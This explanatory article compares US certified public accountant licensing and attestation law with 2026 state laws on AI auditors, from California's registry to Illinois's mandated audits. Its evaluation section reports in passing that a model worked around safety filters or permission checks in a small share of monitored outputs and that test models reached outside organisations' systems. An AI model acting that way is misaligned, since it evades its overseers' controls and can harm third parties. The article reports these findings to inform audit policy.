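# Should only licensed auditors sign AI safety opinions? The CPA licence as a model for frontier AI evaluation

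## Licences, audits and model evaluations: the basic distinctions

A certified public accountant (CPA) is an accountant licensed by a US state board of accountancy. Every state's law reserves the title for licence holders and allows only them to issue certain attestation reports. In an attestation report, an independent practitioner follows professional standards to reach a signed conclusion about someone else's claim, such as a company's account of its own profits. Lenders and investors who will never see the company's books rely on that report.

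Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, make comparable claims. A developer may state that a new model would give little help to someone trying to build a biological weapon, or that the model's safeguards hold up under attack. Outsiders can rarely check such claims because the company holds most of the evidence. Several American states passed laws in 2026 to bring in outside auditors. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition likened these auditors to the big accounting firms that sign off on the accounts of listed companies. Should the law then let only certified people sign a statement that a frontier AI model is safe?

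Whether only licensed auditors should sign AI safety opinions is a harder question than it looks, because "certified" can describe anything from a private diploma to a legal monopoly, and people use "audit" for at least three different kinds of work.

### Grades of control over an occupation

Registration is the lightest form of control. A worker gives the state a name, an address and a description of services, and nobody checks the worker's training. *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (National Governors Association, 2022) gives construction contractors as an example. Registration is still compulsory, so a contractor who hasn't registered may not take the job.

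Private bodies grant voluntary certification, which gives the holder no special legal right to do the work. A technician who draws blood can earn a certificate from the National Phlebotomy Association, and a clinic may prefer to hire someone who has one, but in most states technicians without it may do the same job.

When a title is reserved, the state restricts who may use it but lets anyone do the work. One British example is the chartered surveyor, which *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) mentions in its study of people who assess AI systems for a living. Anyone may inspect a house for a buyer and report on any damp, but only a qualified member of the profession may sign as a chartered surveyor. In the United States, this level of regulation is often called state certification, and a person who loses the certificate may continue to practise without the title.

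A licence with a reserved act bars unlicensed people from doing the work itself, whatever title they use. In medicine, the standard example, anyone who treats patients as a physician without a licence breaks the law, and a doctor who loses the licence must stop practising. The US Supreme Court upheld a state's power to impose such a licence in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889).

Accreditation applies to organisations. An official body examines whether a laboratory or inspection company is competent and follows the relevant standards, as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service does for hospital laboratories that test blood. Groves and colleagues use "certification" for people and "accreditation" for organisations. The difference matters for AI because teams do most of the testing, and a team may have no single member with all the skills the work needs.

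Job titles are a poor guide to the grade of regulation. A registered nurse in Minnesota holds a licence, as the Minnesota House of Representatives notes in an overview of health occupations. A "certified nurse aide" generally needs the certificate to work in a nursing home, so the National Governors Association counts that as a licence too. Registered dietitians get their registration from a private commission, and state licensing is separate, as the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics explains in *Regulation of Food, Nutrition and Health*. A certified public accountant's certificate also works as a licence, with both a reserved title and a reserved act. Most cases can be sorted by asking whether someone without the credential may use the title and whether they may do the work.

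Nebraska's guidance on health occupations, quoted by the National Governors Association, sets four conditions for requiring a licence. The potential harm to the public must be serious enough to justify restricting entry. Practitioners must work independently, without close supervision. The scope of practice must be clear enough to distinguish from that of other regulated occupations, and the acts within it should not belong mostly to the public at large. None of these conditions is specific to health care, and AI evaluation probably has the most trouble meeting the demand for a clear scope. States have already started at different levels of regulation. In 2026 California set up a register of AI auditors, while Virginia ordered a study of a licence.

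Control can also continue after people enter a profession. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, describes an alternative called output regulation, in which anyone may start work but an authority monitors performance and can force out those who fall below the standard. The CPA system both restricts entry and polices the work, and it divides these tasks among several bodies.

### The bodies of the CPA system

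Fifty-five boards of accountancy, covering the states, the District of Columbia and four territories, issue CPA licences, write rules of conduct, investigate complaints and discipline offenders, according to *Exam Partners* by the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy (NASBA). The California Board of Accountancy alone regulates about 115,000 people and firms, according to its *Functions and History of the CBA*. NASBA links the boards and helps many of them handle examination candidates, but it cannot license anyone. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the national professional association, prepares and scores the examination. With NASBA, it also publishes the *Uniform Accountancy Act* (2025), a model law now in its ninth edition, which states adopt in whole or part.

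The AICPA writes most of the standards that practitioners follow. Its Auditing Standards Board is responsible for the attestation standards and, as the Journal of Accountancy set out, for the standards for audits of unlisted companies. Auditors of listed companies answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets standards for them, inspects their work and disciplines them. The Center for Audit Quality's *Regulation 101* (2021) explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, appoints the PCAOB's five members and approves its budget and rules. Auditors do not choose the accounting rules against which they judge a listed company's statements, because another body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes them.

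These standards keep changing. The AICPA (2024) announced revisions to the attestation standards in May 2024, and in June 2026 the GAO (2026), the federal government's audit office, was commenting on drafts of the next set. The PCAOB updated its agenda for new standards in November 2026 (Prickett, 2026). A licensed profession can evidently work with changing standards, as long as some standard is in force when the auditor signs.

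### Model evaluation and the people who do it

Model evaluation means testing an AI model to learn what it can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. Developers publish many of the results in system cards, the technical reports released with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with stricter and looser safeguards, reports findings of all three kinds. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. Anthropic also monitored internal use and found that the model worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. The company had found no jailbreaks (techniques that get a model past its safeguards)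 of critical severity in Fable 5.1.

Anthropic ran most of those evaluations itself, and outside evaluators supplied further results. One was METR, a non-profit whose tests of the model's ability to automate AI research agreed with Anthropic's own assessment. Transluce is another non-profit evaluator. Irregular, a commercial evaluator, has run cybersecurity tests for Anthropic, and such testing can itself do damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left test systems connected to the live internet. Anthropic later found three incidents, across 141,006 test runs, in which its models had reached the working systems of outside organisations.

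Governments test models too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then addressed them. The UK institute and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, both tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

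By June 2025, the British arm of the accounting firm PwC was checking clients' chatbots for accuracy and bias and planning a wider AI assurance service, according to the Financial Times article *Big Four Firms Race to Develop Audits for AI Products* (2025). Deloitte, another accounting firm, sells controls and assurance for the AI that companies use in areas such as financial reporting. This is assurance work, but it is very different from testing whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon. Other reviewers assess developers' documents without testing the model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a Norwegian research centre, compares several developers' system cards to judge how open and checkable they are.

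How much outsiders can learn depends heavily on the developer. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. Those with more access usually worked with the developer's agreement, under confidential contracts negotiated individually. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet existed for a rigorous audit.

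The contracts also complicate the word "independent". Groves and colleagues call an assessment first-party if the company assesses itself, second-party if the assessor is under contract with the company, and third-party if the reviewers have no such contract. Under these strict definitions, an evaluator with privileged access under contract is second-party, and so is a CPA firm hired by the company it audits. Many writers call both third-party, and Groves and colleagues concede that the line is often blurred in practice.

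### Three jobs under the name of audit

Groves and colleagues distinguish a technical audit, which measures what goes into and comes out of an AI system, from a compliance audit, which checks whether an organisation has completed certain processes or met regulatory requirements. A safety opinion is different from both.

Larkfield is about to release a model called Lark 4. In its published safety framework, the company has promised to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, and to add stronger safeguards to any model that solves more than half of a set of laboratory problems. It has also promised that only forty named employees will have access to the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces.

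An evaluation lab tests Lark 4 by giving it two hundred laboratory problems with the safeguards off, having specialists attempt the same problems, and then repeating the model's test with the safeguards on. The lab reports that the model solved 44% of the problems without safeguards, that the specialists solved 60%, and that the model refused all but six of the requests with safeguards on. These findings describe what happened under stated conditions, and deciding whether 44% is acceptable requires a separate judgment.

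A compliance auditor starts from the framework. The auditor checks that the tests took place before release, compares the access logs with the forty names and interviews staff, then signs a conclusion that Larkfield followed its framework in all material respects during the year. The auditor could do this properly without running the model, but would need enough technical knowledge to recognise whether the tests were the ones promised. Illinois will require this kind of audit from 2028. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach to federal securities law because the state does not judge which models are good or bad.

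The signatory of a safety opinion would have to judge whether the risk of catastrophic harm from Lark 4 is acceptable, or below some stated level. That would mean weighing the test scores, the safeguards, the company's security and what attackers might try, and deciding how much risk is too much. Developers already make such judgements about their own models. In the September system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity testing. Outsiders have begun to review these judgements. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

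Larkfield could pass one kind of check and fail another. It could keep every promise in a weak framework and still release a dangerous model. This is a real possibility, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds. It could also break a promise without causing harm, by letting a forty-first engineer see the weights. The lab's 44% could be accurate even if the real danger of Lark 4 lay in cyberattacks, which nobody had asked the lab to test. A single engagement may well combine several of these tasks, as the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would, but a licensing law would still have to specify which signed conclusion it reserved for licensed auditors.

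Whether signatories should be certified may therefore depend on the job. If only licence holders could test models, academics and independent researchers who probe them through ordinary public access would be breaking the law, and Nebraska's condition about acts that belong to the public weighs against such a restriction. The compliance audit looks most like work CPAs already do. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the large accounting firms know how to audit an organisation against a stated framework, while the evaluation labs have the technical depth. The two co-founded an AI assurance company, so they have an interest in the market they describe. For the safety opinion, the strongest argument for a licence is protection of the public, since people may risk a great deal by relying on a false assurance. The safety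 opinion is also the hardest job to define in a statute, because practitioners have not agreed on what a competent person would need to check before signing.

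## How states protect the CPA title and reserve the attestation report

Accountancy legislators faced much the same problem of definition and mostly avoided it. The Uniform Accountancy Act (UAA), a model law, restricts what an unlicensed person may sign rather than which tasks they may do. An auditor may count stock in a warehouse, write to a bank or recalculate a payroll, and a law that restricted such tasks would also cover much ordinary office work. In their commentary on the Act, AICPA and NASBA call it "a point of fundamental significance" that the audit function depends on issuing an opinion or report, whatever work lies behind it. An accountant who issues one invites other people to rely on it.

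### The name and the signature

Section 14(c) of the Uniform Accountancy Act (UAA) bars people from using the title "Certified Public Accountant", the letters "CPA" or any sign or card suggesting they are CPAs, unless they hold a valid certificate or may practise as a visitor from another state. Firms face a matching rule. The act also bars people without a licence from calling themselves a "chartered accountant" or "licensed accountant", but it makes an exception for "enrolled agent", a title that the Internal Revenue Service gives to some tax practitioners.

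Under section 14(a), only licence holders and visiting CPAs may issue a report on someone's financial statements, or offer or perform any "attest" or compilation service. (In a compilation, an accountant puts a client's figures into the form of financial statements and gives no assurance about them.) Public employees are exempt in the course of their duties, so a government laboratory that tested AI models would need no accountancy licence, whatever form its reports took.

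A person can break either rule without breaking the other. A tax preparer who prints "CPA" on a business card without a licence breaks the title rule, even if the preparer's returns are accurate and he or she never issues an audit report. A retired engineer who signs an audit opinion on a neighbour's company without claiming to be a CPA breaks the rule on reports. Illinois's *Public Act 104-0228*, in force since January 2026, lists unlicensed practice and misuse of the title as separate misdemeanours.

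More states protect the CPA title than reserve the attestation report. According to AICPA and NASBA, a few states still let unlicensed people perform any accounting service, including audits, as long as they don't present themselves as CPAs. This is roughly how Britain treats chartered surveyors, whose title is protected but whose work others may also do.

One of the title rules, Section 14(h)(2), could affect people who evaluate AI. It bars unlicensed people from using a title that contains "accountant", "auditor" or "accounting" together with language implying that they hold a CPA licence or have special competence as an accountant or auditor. A machine-learning researcher who signs a report as "lead AI safety auditor" has used one of those words and claimed some competence at auditing. The drafters surely meant financial auditors, and a court would probably read the clause that way, but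 a state that has copied it would be wise to settle the point before creating an official class of AI auditors. California, which already has a register of AI auditors, seems to have less of a problem, because its ban on confusing titles, in an edition of the law published by the California Board of Accountancy, lists five kinds of "accountant" and no auditors.

### What an unlicensed bookkeeper may write

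Under the UAA, a "report" is language that states or implies assurance about the reliability of some information, accompanied by a statement or suggestion that the person issuing it has special knowledge of accounting or auditing. That claim to special knowledge can come from the person's job title or from the wording of the report itself.

Maria, who isn't a CPA, keeps the books of a bakery that wants a bank loan. She may prepare a balance sheet and send it to the bank with the note, "I prepared these statements from the owner's records. I have not audited or reviewed them, and I give no assurance about them." The law bars her from writing, "I have audited these statements, and in my opinion they present fairly, in all material respects, the bakery's financial position." This applies even if the opinion is true and she checked the figures more thoroughly than a hurried CPA would have, because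 she would be inviting the bank to rely on her as it would rely on an auditor.

Adding that she has no accounting qualification would not protect Maria, because Section 14(h)(1) forbids unlicensed people to use the conventional language of CPAs' reports in any statement about someone's financial affairs. The same provision requires each state board to issue "safe harbor" wording that unlicensed people can use without fear of prosecution, and AICPA and NASBA supply a model in their Rule 14-2. A disclaimer in Maria's own plain words is safer than one borrowed from an auditor, because readers take some of the profession's standard disclaimers to imply a degree of assurance, and the UAA counts those as reports too. She also must not claim to have followed the AICPA's standards for accounting and review services.

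Anyone may do other accounting work, such as keeping books, preparing tax returns, advising managers or drawing up financial statements without issuing a report on them. A CPA who does this work still answers to the state board for it, but an unlicensed competitor does not. If a CPA and a software engineer both carelessly tested the same chatbot for the same client, the board could discipline only the CPA.

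AICPA and NASBA accept that only a substantial public interest justifies restricting who may do a job. They argue that attestation meets this test better than anything else CPAs do, because it requires the most skill and because strangers who cannot judge the practitioner rely on it and bear the loss if it is wrong. The public is in a similar position when a company publishes claims about the safety of its models. But the argument depends on skill as well as reliance, and whether attesting to those claims requires a CPA's particular skills is a separate question.

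### Five services that count as "attest"

The definition in section 3(b) has five categories, based on the professional standards the practitioner uses. Three are audits and other engagements under the AICPA's auditing standards, reviews of financial statements under its accounting and review standards, and any engagement under the standards of the PCAOB, which oversees listed companies' auditors. The other two fall under the AICPA's attestation standards: examinations of financial forecasts, and all other examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures engagements.

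In an examination, the practitioner gives a positive opinion that a claim is fairly stated, which provides reasonable assurance. A review provides limited assurance, and the practitioner reports having found nothing that calls for a material change to the claim. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out steps agreed beforehand and reports the results without giving an opinion. For Larkfield, the imaginary developer that promised to let only forty employees access its model's weights, the only step might be to compare each month's access log with the forty names and report every mismatch.

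The fifth category includes examinations of non-financial subjects, such as a factory's emissions or a developer's access logs, but only if the practitioner works under the AICPA's attestation standards. AICPA and NASBA confirm in their introduction that people without a licence can still provide other attestation services.

### Why the signature needs a licensed firm as well

Under sections 6(a) and 14(k) of the UAA, a licensed CPA may perform attest services only through a firm that holds its own permit or an out-of-state firm that qualifies for an exemption. This applies even to a CPA who practises alone, because the UAA counts a sole proprietorship as a firm. An individual CPA may still issue a compilation through an ordinary business if they meet certain conditions, including naming the business in the report and undergoing peer review, a check of the work by other CPAs.

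To get a permit, a firm must show that licensed CPAs hold a simple majority of both the financial interests and the votes. Other owners must be of good character and take an active part in the firm. The firm must put a certificate holder in charge of all its attest work. Whoever supervises that work and signs the report must also meet the competency requirements in the professional standards. The permit lasts no more than three years, and the firm must undergo peer review to renew it. If a change of ownership puts the firm in breach, it has a reasonable time to correct the problem before the board suspends or revokes the permit.

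These rules would be awkward for AI evaluators. Suppose that four machine-learning researchers own an evaluation lab and hire an experienced CPA to sign its reports. The CPA has a valid licence, but the lab cannot get a permit while the researchers control it. They could sell a majority stake to CPAs. More plausibly, the CPA could join a licensed firm and bring the researchers onto its team as specialists. California's accountancy law allows for that sort of arrangement by letting unlicensed assistants work under a CPA's control and supervision, provided that they issue no statements in their own names.

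Some licensed CPAs cannot sign attest reports. In California, a CPA needs at least 500 hours of attest experience before signing one, according to a bill summary from the state legislature. Many people there can therefore lawfully call themselves CPAs but cannot sign an audit.

### New York, Illinois and California

The statutes of three large states differ from the UAA in ways that matter for work outside finance.

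New York comes fairly close. *Section 7401-A* (New York State Senate, 2014) defines attest services as audits, reviews of financial statements, examinations under attestation standards, and PCAOB engagements, all of which require the licensee to be independent. The list omits agreed-upon procedures and reviews of anything other than financial statements. If Larkfield hired someone, under the AICPA's standards, to match its access logs to the forty names and report the mismatches, the UAA would reserve that job for CPAs, but New York's definition would not. *N.Y. Education Law Section 7401* (New York State Senate) also places general accounting, tax and advisory services within the practice of public accountancy, but a separate exemption, reproduced in FindLaw's *Education Law*, lets unlicensed people provide them.

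New York's definition, unlike the UAA's, extends to attestation standards written by a federal agency, or by a recognised national or international accountancy body, if the state's education department accepts them. On that wording, if a federal agency wrote attestation standards for AI models and the department accepted them, examinations under those standards would be reserved for CPAs. This could happen without the legislature considering whether accountants were the right people to do them.

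The Illinois General Assembly's *Accountancy activities* divides services into three tiers. Only licensed CPAs may perform the first, which covers reports that give assurance on a financial statement or disclaim an opinion after an audit. The second covers other engagements under the AICPA's attestation standards and is also open to registered CPAs, who hold a separate credential that carries the title. The third covers bookkeeping, tax and consulting, and is unrestricted. These limits apply to people who offer the services "using the CPA title". That condition hardly matters for financial audits, because another section treats anyone who signs such a report as practising as a licensed CPA. The law is less clear about an unlicensed person who attests to something else without mentioning the title. A general ban on unauthorised practice might cover the case, but Illinois defines "report" only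 by reference to financial statements.

That uncertainty could become a practical problem in 2028, when Illinois will start requiring compliance audits of AI developers. The accountancy provisions are scheduled for repeal on January 1, 2029, so legislators will have an occasion to resolve the uncertainty.

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 5051*, public accountancy includes paid services that involve an audit, verification or investigation of financial transactions and accounting records. The state restricts this work as well as the signature. If the bank paid an unlicensed investigator to verify the bakery's ledger, that person would appear to need a permit for the work itself, whatever they wrote afterwards. Maria could still do her work, because the law exempts bookkeeping. Tax preparation, financial planning and management consulting count as public accountancy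 only when a CPA or another licensed public accountant performs them.

Outside finance, California reserves much less for CPAs than the UAA does. The California Board of Accountancy's *Definition of Attest Services and Attest Report* (2010) lists audits, reviews of financial statements and examinations of financial forecasts, but has no equivalent of the UAA's fifth category. This definition governs the experience rule and some work by visiting CPAs.

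Penalties also vary by state. The UAA makes a knowing violation a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine set by each state, or both. A board can also ask a court for an injunction when it believes that someone has broken the rules or is about to, and it need not show that the person knew the law. One unlawful act is enough, without proof of a pattern. Illinois's *Unlicensed practice; violation; civil penalty* adds a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each offence. California's *Business and Professions Code section 5120* sets a maximum of six months in jail, a $1,000 fine or both. A fine of that size would hardly trouble a company that sold unlicensed audits, so the injunction is probably the more serious threat.

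### How reports on computer security came under the CPA signature

Until 2014 the UAA reserved little work for CPAs outside financial statements. Its definition of "attest" included only one type of engagement under the AICPA's attestation standards, the examination of a financial forecast. Many companies pay an outside business to run their payroll or process their claims, and their auditors need to know whether that business has sound controls. CPAs had reported on such controls under an auditing standard, SAS 70. When the AICPA reissued it as an attestation standard, SSAE 16, this service no longer fell under the UAA's definition, and non-CPAs became free to perform it. The Journal of Accountancy's *Firm mobility and updated definition of attest included in updated UAA* (2014) explained that this was an accident.

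AICPA and NASBA's *Exposure Draft of Uniform Accountancy Act* (2013) proposed a repair that went well beyond restoring the lost service. It deleted the words "financial statement" from the opening of the definition, added the broad fifth category, and redefined "report" to cover any "attested information". Clients had begun to ask for assurance on greenhouse gases, sustainability and cloud computing, and some non-CPAs were providing it under the CPAs' own standards. The drafters feared that the public would think these people were as well qualified as CPAs. They also wanted a definition that would not need major amendment whenever clients wanted a new kind of service.

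This argument has some force, because a reader who sees the AICPA's standards cited in a report may reasonably assume that the signatory has passed the profession's examination and is subject to its code of conduct and peer review. The Journal of Accountancy pointed out that non-CPAs have no such obligations. But the draft gave no example of a reader misled by an unlicensed practitioner's report, and the AICPA represents the people who gained the exclusive right. Reserving the standards for CPAs also does not show that a CPA understands greenhouse gases better than an environmental engineer does.

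More than 40% of states already had wording similar to the new definition when the change was announced in 2014, and 44 jurisdictions had adopted it by 2017, according to the newsletter *UAA 7th Edition Updates Making Progress in State Legislatures*. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the AICPA changed its own membership rules to match, so that firms doing any of this work had to meet its CPA ownership requirements.

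Reports on computer security show what the profession gained. SAS 70 and its successor dealt with controls that affect a customer's accounts. Customers and company boards also wanted independent reports on other controls, so the AICPA developed a family of Service Organization Control (SOC) reports, according to the Journal of Accountancy. In a SOC 2 report, a CPA firm gives its opinion on whether a service company's controls, such as those over security, meet the AICPA's published criteria. A hospital might ask for one before trusting a cloud company with patients' records.

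Giles (2024), a CPA whose firm answers clients' questions about SOC reports, concedes in *Why do SOC reports have to be issued by a CPA firm* that the work generally has nothing to do with accounting. Giles says a CPA firm must still issue the reports because the AICPA wrote both the standards and the criteria, and only a licensed CPA firm may perform the service under them. The restriction applies mainly to who signs the report. Non-CPAs may work on the team, and Giles thinks a mix of CPAs and non-CPAs serves clients best.

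State law supports the AICPA's rule in most places. A speaker in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* makes the broader claim that state law requires licensed CPAs to perform attestation engagements of this kind. That claim fits the states that have adopted the 2014 definition, but it fits California less well because the restrictions there focus mainly on financial records. A non-CPA who issued a "SOC 2 report" in California would still be misdescribing it, because the AICPA's standards require a licensed firm.

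In states with the 2014 wording, therefore, only CPAs may already issue AICPA-standard reports on the controls around an AI model. A CPA firm could examine Larkfield's claim about access to the weights and write: "We conducted our examination under the AICPA's attestation standards. In our opinion, the company's statement is fairly stated, in all material respects." An unlicensed security consultancy could read the same logs, interview the same staff and write: "We compared a year of access logs with the company's list, using the method described below, and found no access by anyone else." The consultancy's findings might be just as useful to a reader who understood the method, but other readers would have more protection with the CPA firm, because a state board could investigate a complaint about the firm.

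The consultancy could probably also offer an opinion in its own words, because the UAA's ban on auditors' conventional phrases covers statements about financial affairs, not access logs. But according to the drafters' commentary, section 14(a) is also meant to stop unlicensed people from issuing reports in language "deceptively similar" to the attestation standards. The consultancy's legal risk would therefore grow as its report came to resemble a CPA's.

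The value of the exclusive right depends on what customers and legislators require. A hospital that insists on a SOC 2 report rules out every unlicensed assessor, however skilled. If a state required AI developers to obtain an examination under the AICPA's attestation standards, it would give the work to CPA firms without creating a new licence or mentioning accountants. If it required only an "audit" by a qualified third party, most accountancy laws would let evaluation labs compete, and legislators would have to decide who counted as qualified.

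## The American laws of 2026 on who may audit AI developers

Three state legislatures faced that decision in 2026 and reached different results. California will make auditors register before they sell a certain kind of AI audit, but it won't test them. Illinois will make the largest developers hire an auditor every year, and its law describes a suitable auditor but doesn't appoint anyone to check that auditors fit the description. Virginia's legislators started with a licensing bill but ended up with a study instead. In Congress, two members of the House drafted a federal licence, closer to the CPA model, for organisations that would judge whether a developer had reduced its risks enough.

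### California's register of AI auditors

AB 1405 became chapter 178 of California's statutes of 2026 on September 9. Its central rule, which takes effect on January 1, 2029, bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology.

The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered AI audit as an assessment of "internal controls, processes, or systems implemented for an AI system or model" on which compliance with state law depends. California already requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. If Larkfield, the imaginary developer of Lark 4, hired an auditor to check that it had followed its framework, the auditor would therefore have to register. The lab that gave Lark 4 two hundred laboratory problems would not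 have to register if it only reported how the model had done. The lab would still be an "AI auditor", which is AB 1405's term for anyone who assesses an AI model on behalf of a third party, but the ban applies only to covered audits.

California has thus restricted who may perform compliance audits but left model testing open to everyone. The legislature seems to have done this deliberately. SB 813, which became law on the same day, uses the same definition, but CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves an earlier version in which a covered audit assessed whether a model met minimum legal requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Legislators replaced that wording, so the auditor's conclusion concerns the company's own arrangements rather than the model.

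It isn't always clear whether a lab's work counts as a covered audit. Suppose that Larkfield's framework promises that Lark 4 will refuse requests for help with weapons, and the company asks the lab to test whether it does. State law requires Larkfield to follow its framework, so the safeguards look like systems on which compliance depends, and a test of them might count as a covered audit. But AB 1405 doesn't define "audit", and a court could reasonably decide that a lab hasn't conducted one if it reports a refusal rate without concluding whether Larkfield kept that promise. A cautious lab would probably register anyway, because registering is easy.

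An applicant tells the agency its business name and contact details, the California laws under which it conducts audits, and any certifications or accreditations it holds, and describes its services in no more than 500 words. It must also supply a standard operating procedure that lists the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods, though it may black out trade secrets. It pays an annual fee, which may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The agency then issues a registration number and publishes the information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

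AB 1405 requires no examination and sets no minimum education or experience. It gives the agency no express power to reject an applicant whose methods are poor, and an auditor with no certifications can leave the line for them blank. Readers must therefore judge auditors by what they disclose, whereas CPAs have to pass an examination. Disclosure will help some readers more than others. Larkfield employs people who could spot weak tests in an auditor's operating procedure, but most members of the public could not.

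When an audit begins, a registered auditor must ensure that the people assigned to it "collectively possess" the knowledge, skills and abilities it needs, including any specialised expertise. This is the nearest thing to a test of skill. Applying the requirement to the team as a whole suits AI work, but nobody examines the team beforehand, so the rule will matter mainly after a complaint.

Auditors must also follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones are available. The agency can adopt further professional standards on competence and conduct without new legislation. It probably could not use that power to create an entry examination, because the power covers standards that registered auditors must meet, not conditions for registration.

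### What a registered auditor signs

After the audit, the auditor gives the company a report on the scope and results, with supporting documents and, where appropriate, remedies for each deficiency. The auditor must state in the report whether the company has implemented and followed its own safety protocols within the scope. The auditor must also disclose anything within the scope that wasn't assessed and any material gaps in evidence or access. This disclosure requirement could be one of the more useful provisions, because developers have often given outside evaluators no more access than an ordinary user has.

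The auditor then signs and dates a statement about the audit. For Larkfield it might read, "We conducted this audit in accordance with the requirements of California's AI auditor law." This statement covers much less than a CPA's opinion because the auditor vouches only for the procedure. An auditor could properly sign it even after finding that a forty-first engineer had been able to see the weights all year. The findings appear elsewhere in the report, and the law doesn't prescribe wording for an overall conclusion. It also doesn't require a named individual to sign, because an "AI auditor" can be a corporation.

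Under AB 1405, the report goes to the audited company, and nobody has to publish it. A developer could announce that it had passed an audit by a registered auditor without disclosing the list of limitations.

### How California treats CPAs

A CPA who wants to conduct covered audits must register like anyone else, but can then meet much of AB 1405 by following the accounting profession's own rules. This applies to CPAs licensed in California, visiting CPAs with the right to practise there, and firms with a California permit, including their employees. Their reports meet the rules on content if they cover the required subjects and the auditors comply with the state's accountancy law, the AICPA's code of conduct and any applicable AICPA attestation standards. Complying with the same accountancy rules also satisfies AB 1405's standards of independence and competence.

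This matters most for competence. An accounting firm that audited Larkfield would satisfy California's rule on specialised expertise by satisfying the AICPA's code, which also requires professional competence and so forbids a firm to take on work beyond its abilities. But other accountants would largely decide whether the firm had met that requirement, and they may not be the best people to recognise a badly designed safeguard test.

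Anyone may report a registered auditor through the agency's website, and the agency may investigate. The agency may refer a violation to the Attorney General and remove the auditor from the register, though it must first give the auditor written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. If the agency determines that a CPA or accounting firm in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate under its own procedures and report back. The text doesn't make clear whether the agency itself could remove the CPA from the register in the meantime.

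A complaint that a firm had misread a log of jailbreak attempts would therefore go to a board that specialises in accountancy. The board can impose the stronger sanction, because a CPA who loses a licence can no longer practise as one. An unlicensed auditor who is removed from the register loses only the right to conduct covered audits. That person may still test models and, because AB 1405 protects no title, may still use the name "AI auditor". AB 1405 does require registered auditors to show their registration numbers in advertisements for covered audits. Unlike the Uniform Accountancy Act, it contains no fine or criminal penalty of its own, even for someone who never registers.

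### A voluntary designation for verifiers

SB 813, chapter 179 of 2026, does roughly the reverse of AB 1405. It lets the state recognise auditors' expertise but reserves no work for recognised auditors. The act defines an independent verification organization (IVO) as an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI model and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. Universities, non-profits, companies and individuals may apply.

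The agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish its application requirements and its criteria for designation. Applicants will have to show their qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, how applicants assess risk, whether their staff have enough technical expertise, and whether they are independent of the companies they assess. It must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, with possible grounds including misrepresentation, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity, which matter because these organisations may handle unreleased models.

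SB 813 provides for a kind of entry test, which the agency has yet to write. The agency must convene working groups to help, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know more than most officials about what a competent evaluation involves. They will also help choose the tests that their own employers may face, which CPAs' clients don't usually get to do.

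The act expressly does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit in order to develop or deploy a model in California. One earlier version would have put a new state commission on AI standards and safety in charge of the scheme. Another would have given a developer whose model held a certificate a presumption, in a lawsuit over injury or damage, that it had taken reasonable care. Neither provision was enacted. Under the final law, an audit performed to one of the identified standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a lawsuit. That gives developers some reason to pay for an audit, but a much weaker one than the presumption would have given.

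SB 813 also leaves unclear whether a lab that only tests models can qualify as an IVO, so the agency will have to decide. An IVO must be an AI auditor, defined as someone who conducts covered audits, which means compliance work. But an IVO earns its designation through expertise in assessing risk, and under a later clause it need not conduct compliance audits to register. Excluding a lab that only tests models would be odd, since it may well know more about risk than any other applicant.

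SB 813 sets no date for the first designation. It also does not forbid an organisation without a designation from calling itself an independent verification organization, though falsely claiming to have the state's designation might well break other laws.

### Illinois and the next-door neighbour

Illinois requires some AI developers to undergo third-party audits but has not created a class of auditors to perform them. It became the first state to require such audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The requirement applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

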